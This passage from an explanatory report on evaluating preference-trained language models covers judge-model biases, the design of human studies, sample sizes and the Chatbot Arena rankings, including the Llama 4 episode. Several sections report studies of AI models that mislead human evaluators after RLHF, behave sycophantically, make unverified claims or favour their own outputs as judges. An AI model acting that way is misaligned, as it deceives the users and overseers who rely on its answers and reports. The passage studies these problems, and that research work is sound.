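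Most of these judges preferred markdown more strongly than people did. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Sixty human choices are too few to show that people prefer markdown, but the gap between people and most of the judges is hard to dismiss.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict the length results. They found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They interpret this as a large improvement since 2023, but they used one set of judging instructions and caution against generalizing.

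The researchers' values for length bias are surprisingly close to zero. In AlpacaEval's data, which the null-model paper by Zheng and colleagues reproduces, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68%. If people's votes on MT-Bench follow a similar pattern, a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation with length even if it has no bias. The low values may reflect how the researchers measured length bias. Controlled pairs, as in *Judging the Judges*, give clearer evidence, but none of the five judges in that study dates from 2026.

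### Position

Position bias is easier to measure because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50%. On MT-Bench, the difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated the same comparisons, which shows that repetition alone can't detect this bias.

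A judge that favors neither position overall can still be unreliable. A judge that picks at random chooses the first answer half the time, so its measured position bias is zero, but it changes its preferred answer half the time when the two are swapped. Evaluations therefore also need to measure this reversal rate. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 judges and found a median of about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items are harder and have objectively correct answers. They cite earlier studies with rates of 25 to 50%.

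The improvement doesn't extend to every judge still in use. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families as judges in *Who Judges Matters*. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. Choosing at random would reverse half, so these judges must often have picked an answer because of its position.

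Order probably matters most when the answers are close in quality, which may be why Liu and colleagues had to discard so many of GPT-4o's comparisons.

### A judge's own model family

If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to all others, the judge may be biased or the answers may be better. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. No judge compared answers that it had written. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four judges supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

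The Qwen and Yi judges had the same bias towards their own families' answers once the researchers allowed for answer quality. Before that adjustment, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the average for the other families, while the Yi judge showed practically no difference. This comparison alone would have been misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality hardly changed the estimate of bias.

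One likely explanation is familiarity. Each judge assigned a higher probability to text from its own family, and including that probability in the fitted model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that familiarity causes the preference.

The evidence that newer judges favour their own output is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections. Seven judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Two of the ten judges hardly distinguished between selections, because at least 81% of their ratings for each quality fell on two neighbouring scores. After the researchers excluded these two and adjusted for the quality of the selections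 and the strictness of the judges, the advantage judges gave their own selections was 0.003 on a 7-point scale.

The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, who had made a selection. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whoever had really made them. Evaluators should therefore hide the source of each answer.

This result doesn't refute the one from *Who Judges Matters*. The story elements were ready-made sentences, so no judge could favour familiar wording, which is the most likely cause of family preference in written answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test that works with ordinary text. It measures how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, then subtracts how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. The difference measures self-preference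 separately from the judge's difficulty with hard questions.

In a before-and-after comparison, both checkpoints belong to the same family, so much of the judge's bias toward its own family cancels out. The bias can return if the judge's family also supplied the training data. If GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for training and later judges the result, the aligned model may score higher because it has learned GPT-4o's preferences, an advantage the reference model lacks. A judge from another family is a useful check for this effect.

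### Better detection of errors

Judges have improved most clearly at recognizing correct answers. The figures below come from Norman and colleagues, who turned off extended reasoning in the models that have it.

| Judge | Released | Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | Agreement with the answer key on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
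| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |

Judges' agreement with human votes on MT-Bench has hardly changed since GPT-4 reached 85% in 2023. Two people agreed only 81% of the time, so a better judge could hardly score much higher. On JudgeBench, the best 2026 judges were right about 96% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, which judged the altered answers in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, was right only about two thirds of the time. A current judge might well penalize the wrong facts more heavily, but testing that would require repeating the experiment.

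Judges still miss many subtler errors. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on scientific claims that may go further than their evidence. To give an invented example, an edit might change "the drug may lower blood pressure in older men" to "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. At thresholds that kept the judges steady under 94.5% of harmless edits, they reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

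The judges detected claims that had been broadened to cover more people or situations 12 percentage points more often than claims that had only been made more confident. The difficulty with added confidence matters for alignment because preference training may teach a model to sound more certain. A judge that fails to detect that a "may" was removed could reward the smoother sentence.

### What the remedies achieve

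The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does. Soumik compared this remedy with other methods on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The rubric had scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The figures show agreement with human votes, and a tie counted as correct only if the human vote was also a tie.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
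|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 5 points. A rubric alone produced little improvement. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three gains were statistically significant: Claude's with reasoning, Claude's with all three methods, and Flash's with all three methods.

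Higher agreement did not always mean less bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's bias toward markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that bias to 0.49. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one of its four judges lacked the length bias of the others, a difference that a single figure for agreement with people can hide.

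Judging each pair in both orders can reduce accuracy when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive, all five judges' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The method records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, and on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. This matters less when calculating a win rate, because a tie still earns half a point.

A panel of several judges can reduce errors that its members don't share, but it can't remove a bias that most of them have, such as the preference for markdown. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel, so evaluators should choose the panel before seeing the results.

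Reference answers help judges grade mathematics, as tests of GPT-4 on MT-Bench showed. They are less useful for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a travel blog post. When a question has a single right answer, the developer can often check the reply with a program instead of using a judge.

Length control, described in the previous section, also has limits. The null model's length-controlled win rate was almost 10 points higher than its raw one, because the correction rewarded its short text. A cruder control can reverse length bias. RewardBench, a test set for judges, limits the length of the correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of its pairs, so a model could do better than chance by always choosing the shorter one.

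### Whether a gain in style is a real gain

The most serious objection to preference benchmarks is that a rising score may reflect only style. But people care about style. A clear list of steps is easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a polite answer is more pleasant than a sarcastic one. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only surface features and matched up to 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. People may be rewarding appearance, or good answers may tend to look different from bad ones.

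A preference benchmark can justifiably count style, but only as much as people do. Suppose training does nothing except turn plain prose into markdown. If the judge prefers markdown 85% of the time, roughly the average for the four susceptible judges, the aligned model's win rate against the reference model is 85%. If people prefer markdown 57% of the time, the win rate with human judges would be 57%. Human preference would then account for 7 points of the gain over an even result, and the judge's excess preference for markdown would account for the other 28.

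Capability scores can show whether such a gain came with a loss elsewhere. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO on the UltraFeedback comparisons. The first column names the data used for SFT.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
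|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Arena-Hard score rose in all three cases while world knowledge fell slightly. The drops in knowledge are larger than the stated uncertainty of half a point on each score, so better knowledge can't explain the higher preference scores. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The Magpie model also became clearly safer, so its training changed more than its style, although Arena-Hard's technical questions would hardly reward the added safety.

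If the capability scores had stayed level, they would not have settled the question, because MMLU can't distinguish a model that keeps all its knowledge and explains it better from one that keeps it and merely adds headings. Capability tests may also miss new errors in long answers. For example, a model that picks the right option about insulin may still add a false detail when a user asks for an explanation.

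Developers can check the facts in both models' answers to the preference benchmark's own requests. They can also remove the formatting from both sets of answers, or have an editor make them similar in length, and run the judge again. If a win rate of 60% falls to 52%, most of the measured gain depended on presentation. If it stays near 60%, formatting is an unlikely explanation. Neither result shows how much users value the presentation, so the developer still has to show people the original answers.

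## Human evaluation in controlled studies

Human evaluation does three things that automatic tests do badly. It shows whether a judge model's ratings match people's on the prompts a particular product receives, which agreement on MT-Bench can't establish. It helps developers decide whether to release a new model when it scores almost the same as the old one, or when a bad answer could do serious harm. It also reveals faults that no benchmark tests for.

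Raters are most useful for finding unexpected faults when they explain their choices. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked graders to justify each choice between a model's work and a human expert's. The justifications revealed faults that MMLU and HumanEval do not test for. Gemini and Grok often promised a file without delivering it, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which a better prompt eliminated.

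### From prompts to verdicts

The developer first draws a random sample of prompts from the product's traffic, leaving out any that appeared in training. Rare but dangerous requests need a separate sample, since a random draw of 500 prompts might contain none. The developer fixes both samples before anyone sees the answers, so that it can't choose prompts that favor the aligned model. The reference model and the aligned model then answer every prompt with the same settings.

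Raters see the two answers without the models' names, and the software randomizes which answer appears on the left. Raters may sometimes still be able to tell which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Two checkpoints of one model are harder to tell apart, unless preference training has given the new one a noticeable habit. To check whether raters can tell the models apart, the developer can ask them at the end to guess which answers came from the same model.

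A rater's next message depends on the model's previous reply, so separate conversations with two models soon stop being comparable. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, avoided this by sending each participant's messages to both models at once. Their 23,404 participants chose their own topics and continued for at least three turns before comparing the models.

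Raters should be able to declare a tie, because a forced choice between equally good answers adds noise. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants declared a tie in 10% of their overall verdicts but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations may not show which model is safer, so developers comparing models on safety need prompts that test it.

The developer should ask separately whether each answer is correct and which one people prefer, ideally using different raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paired some requests with answers to other requests. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, yet crowd workers (people recruited online for short paid tasks) marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it affect their detailed ratings.

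The misplaced answers also served as an attention check. Raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. For expert work, Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and to complete an interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

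$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an automated grader and human experts gave the same pass or fail verdict 96.2% of the time. They would have agreed 57.6% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.91. High raw agreement means less when nearly every answer passes, because chance agreement is also high. If two raters each pass 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

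Low agreement can come from a vague question as well as from poor raters. The experts in *MKA* judged specific criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time, while those in *GDPval* gave an overall preference and agreed 71% of the time. Specific criteria make verdicts repeatable, but they miss any merit or fault that nobody listed. Raters may also differ over what deserves credit. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote their own marking schemes before seeing the automated one, and they often gave the same answer different partial credit.

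Disagreement can also reflect real differences in what people value. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. The developer should therefore keep each annotator's verdict as well as the majority verdict.

### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose people truly prefer the aligned model's answer with probability p. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing p from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

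$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\times0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent comparisons.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

A developer who expects a 55% win rate should therefore plan for roughly 800 comparisons, or more if some end in ties. If 10% of comparisons are ties and the aligned model wins 55% of the rest, the study needs about 870. With the 65% tie rate that Petrova and colleagues found for safety, it needs about 2,200.

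The verdicts must also be independent, which they are not if several people judge the same pair or one person judges many pairs. If groups of m verdicts share a prompt or a rater, and any two verdicts in a group have correlation ρ, the required number grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With five raters per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts on the same prompt, a study needs 2.2 times as many verdicts as it would with one rater per prompt. That means about 1,720 verdicts on 345 prompts, instead of 780 verdicts on 780 prompts.

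Collecting many verdicts from each rater can increase the number needed even more. Some people prefer long answers whatever the prompt, and such habits might produce a correlation of 0.05 among one person's verdicts. If each rater judges 40 pairs, the study needs 2.95 times as many verdicts as it would if they were all independent, or about 58 raters. Twenty raters could never be enough, because even an unlimited number of their verdicts would provide only as much information as 20/0.05 = 400 independent ones.

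*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) confirms that accounting for differences between raters raises p-values and the budget needed for a significant result. It recommends collecting more responses per item, which seems to conflict with the formula. Extra responses per item help most when the evaluator wants to know how opinions on each item vary, which a single verdict can't show. To estimate a single win rate, new prompts usually add more information than more verdicts on old ones.

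The analysis has to account for verdicts that share a prompt or a rater. The developer can calculate standard errors clustered by prompt and rater, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts and whole raters. If some prompts have more verdicts than others, averaging the verdicts within each prompt first keeps those prompts from dominating the result.

Repeating the analysis without each rater in turn shows whether the result depends on one person. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations on simulated cases. All four preferred the AI system, and the advantage remained whichever rater the researchers left out. But the advantage ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points on the rating scale, so its direction is much clearer than its size.

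### Checking a judge model against people

A developer can use human verdicts on a small sample to decide whether a judge model may rate the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Their test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge model each agree with the others.

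Suppose Ann and Ben prefer the aligned model's answer, Carla prefers the reference model's, and the judge agrees with Ann and Ben. When the test leaves out Carla, the judge matches both remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the judge wins the item. When it leaves out Ann, she and the judge each match Ben but not Carla, so the item counts as a win for both.

Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if the data show that

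$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon,$$

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half the people after a correction for multiple tests. At least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, with a suitable prompt.

Many studies can't use this method because different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one human verdict on each item with the judge's and tests whether agreement within the group stays non-inferior. About 100 items were often enough for this test.

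A judge that passes a check against human judgments can still misstate the gain from preference training. If the judge and a person disagree on 30 of 100 comparisons, equally often in each direction, the standard error of the difference between the win rates they give the aligned model is about 5.5 points. A sample of this size can't rule out that the judge overstates that win rate by 10 points. Some published checks use even fewer comparisons. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 84%.

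Agreement also depends on how hard the items are. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn, with an average kappa of 0.33. On yes-or-no ratings, the judge model scored 0.93 where all five people agreed and 0.755 where only a plurality did.

Developers can find many of the hard items cheaply by running several judge models and checking where they disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that three models from different companies were less accurate when they disagreed. Experts may struggle with the same items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the models disagreed. A developer can reasonably have experts review such items, but also needs a random sample, because disputed items alone would make the judge look worse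 than it is.

Readers can assess such a check only if the developer describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers report whether they validated an automated grader. If they compared it with human graders, they should also report how many there were, their qualifications and the level of agreement.

### Errors that raters miss

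In Hosking and colleagues' main experiments, which used models from 2023, crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. Other workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's. The crowd missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. It also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, but this does not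 show whether confident wording raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes this problem worse. They compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model they were judging and were paid more for correct decisions.

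| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators put in at least as much effort on the trained model's outputs as they had before training. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, but wrong programs from the trained model could still pass all of those tests. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes evaluators could do little more than search for supporting passages.

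Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

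When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a general reward model, a newer language model, complete passages and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study or the training for the other two settings, although they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming prompts.

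The original human results are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound plausible, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately provides some support for the concern that it does. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, and in a simulated marketplace the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

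A developer can look for the same problem by including questions with known answers in the human study. If raters accept 30% of the reference model's wrong answers and 45% of the aligned model's, the aligned model's errors have become harder to notice. Both figures should come from questions that both models got wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' study, so that differences in question difficulty don't explain the gap.

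### Experts and general readers

Experts and the general public can reach opposite verdicts on the same text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected excerpts in which trained writers and AI models imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They included 28 experts from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

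| AI excerpts | Quality: experts | Quality: general readers | Style: experts | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

With prompted models, kappa for agreement on quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers disagreed widely about particular excerpts, but there were enough of them to show a clear average preference for AI writing. The experts had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they may still have favoured the kind of writing they had been trained to produce.

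The comparison between experts and general readers depended on how their choices were counted. Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed individual choices and found that general readers still favoured the fine-tuned model more than experts did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a closely related analysis, used majority votes and found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. Majority voting counts narrow and unanimous results the same way, so it can hide a difference of this size.

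Experts probably have an advantage when the task requires attention to context. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts labelled some replies to people in distress as dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

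A group of crowd workers can do well enough on other tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert checked 120 labels for hate speech in German and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another. To decide whether a product needs experts, a developer can similarly have one or two of them rate a sample of the crowd's items.

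### Differences between groups of people

Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and compared 28 models. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 54.

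Some of this movement is noise, because each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, about five to seven per possible pair of models, and many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that combines an overall score for each language model with adjustments for each group. Noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than politics, since the groups were similar in size. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in studies of this kind.

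Age made less difference in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covered marketing ideas. Ratings were broadly consistent among evaluators aged 25 to 64. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each provided fewer than 200 evaluations.

When groups differ in their preferences, the average depends on who takes part. Suppose younger people prefer the aligned model 60% of the time and older people 45% of the time. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 52.5%, but if 80% of the product's users are younger, the correct figure for that product is 57%. The developer can reweight the groups to match its users, but should also report the 45%, because older users prefer the model being replaced in most comparisons.

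### Human preference as a standard and as a proxy

Researchers who test judge models usually treat human preference as the standard. No better standard exists for requests with no single right answer, such as a travel blog post, because readers' enjoyment is a large part of the purpose. Calderon and colleagues assume that the evaluator has no answer key and use the views of several people to approximate one.

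Hosking and colleagues argue that preference is an imperfect proxy for how useful an answer is. Wen and colleagues' programming task shows why this matters when choosing a grader. Human verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests, but only 0.49 with whether it was correct. Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63. A developer who chose a grader purely by its agreement with these people would have picked the two-test check over an accurate check of correctness.

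An answer can also please people without benefiting them. Lambert describes sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, as a prominent failure of current RLHF. A user who makes a grandiose claim may prefer the reply that endorses it. Asking more users who share that opinion would measure the preference more precisely but would not correct the bias.

Which position is stronger depends on the task:

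| Task | Most suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, code, facts in a document | An answer key, thorough tests or a check against the source |
| Medical or legal advice | Experts with enough time and the relevant records |
| Replies to someone in distress | Experts' assessment, with the user's own reaction reported separately |
| Fiction for general readers | The preferences of those readers |
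| Tone and layout of equally correct answers | The preferences of the product's users |

Most products receive several of these kinds of request, so an overall win rate combines preferences that should determine which answer is better with preferences that may be mistaken. Where correctness can be checked, a developer can group the pairs by which answers were correct. When both were correct, the win rate measures what people like. When only one was correct, the useful figure is how often people chose the wrong one. If they did so in 40% of such pairs, human preference would be a poor guide to correctness on those prompts, and a judge model that reproduces it would make many of the same mistakes.

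## Public voting and evidence from deployed systems

Developers also learn about people's preferences from votes on a public website and from ratings that customers give a chatbot's answers while using it. Both groups ask their own questions, so the evidence is closer to real use than a benchmark is. However, both sources were misleading in April 2025. A version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on the leading voting site, but the version Meta released did far worse. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that its test users had liked.

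### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or for a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena.

Averaging each model's win rate would be unfair because models face different opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, model A's expected win rate against model B is

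$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}},$$

where s is a model's rating. A lead of 10 points means an expected win rate of 51.4%, a lead of 50 points means 57%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. A model that wins 60% of its votes against opponents rated 1,100 gets a rating of about 1,170. One that wins only half its votes against opponents rated 1,300 gets 1,300.

Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), require at least 1,000 votes before a model's rating appears. With 1,000 votes, the 95% interval still extends roughly 20 points on either side of the rating, so Arena shows each model's rank together with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

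This precision is enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but often not two checkpoints of the same model. If people prefer the aligned checkpoint to the reference checkpoint 55% of the time, its rating should be about 35 points higher. With 1,000 votes on each checkpoint against other opponents, the standard error of that difference is about 16 points, so a significance test would miss the gain nearly 40% of the time. If the same 2,000 votes compared the two checkpoints directly, the test would almost never miss it.

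Arena's visitors also differ from many products' users. Singh and colleagues note that the site attracts developers and limits requests to 12,000 characters. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries, rather than performance in long, consequential tasks. The point about long, consequential tasks is fair, but the one about persuasiveness goes too far, because a visitor who knows the subject or runs the code may well vote for the correct answer.

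### What style control removes

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced the style control that Arena-Hard also uses, which adjusts for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the fitted model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_k \phi_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})\Big),$$

where x is the amount of each feature in an answer and φ measures how much voters favour that feature. The style-controlled rating uses only r. According to the analysis, now on Arena's site, length had the largest effect and the other three mattered much less.

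In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive. Arena acknowledges that the adjustment is observational, and like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may remove some real quality. It also corrects only for features that researchers have chosen to measure, so it can miss a habit of agreeing with the user, which adds no headings and need not add length.

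### The Llama 4 submission

Meta submitted a model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" to the site in spring 2025. It ranked second, but dropped to fifth with style control. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version" for this test.

Visitors then voted on the version of Maverick that Meta had released to the public. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were months old. It was in 32nd place, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

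The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model and announced a policy change, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta told The Verge that it tested many versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

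The votes for the experimental model were real, and people apparently did like its answers, but it was a mistake to treat its rank as evidence about a different model. Style control moved it down only three places, while the released model ranked about 30 places lower, so length and formatting probably explain little of the gap. Meta may also have changed tone, content or something else between the two versions. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell which changes mattered or whether the chat version lost any capability. A developer who reports both halves of the paired test has to take both scores from the same checkpoint.

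### Private tests before release

Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, Singh and colleagues reported that some developers had tested many anonymous variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 such variants before the release of Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Their study covered about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

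Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that submits its own models to the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner is usually the luckiest. The table gives rough estimates of this inflation, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

| Equally good variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each (points) | With 3,000 votes each (points) |
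|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

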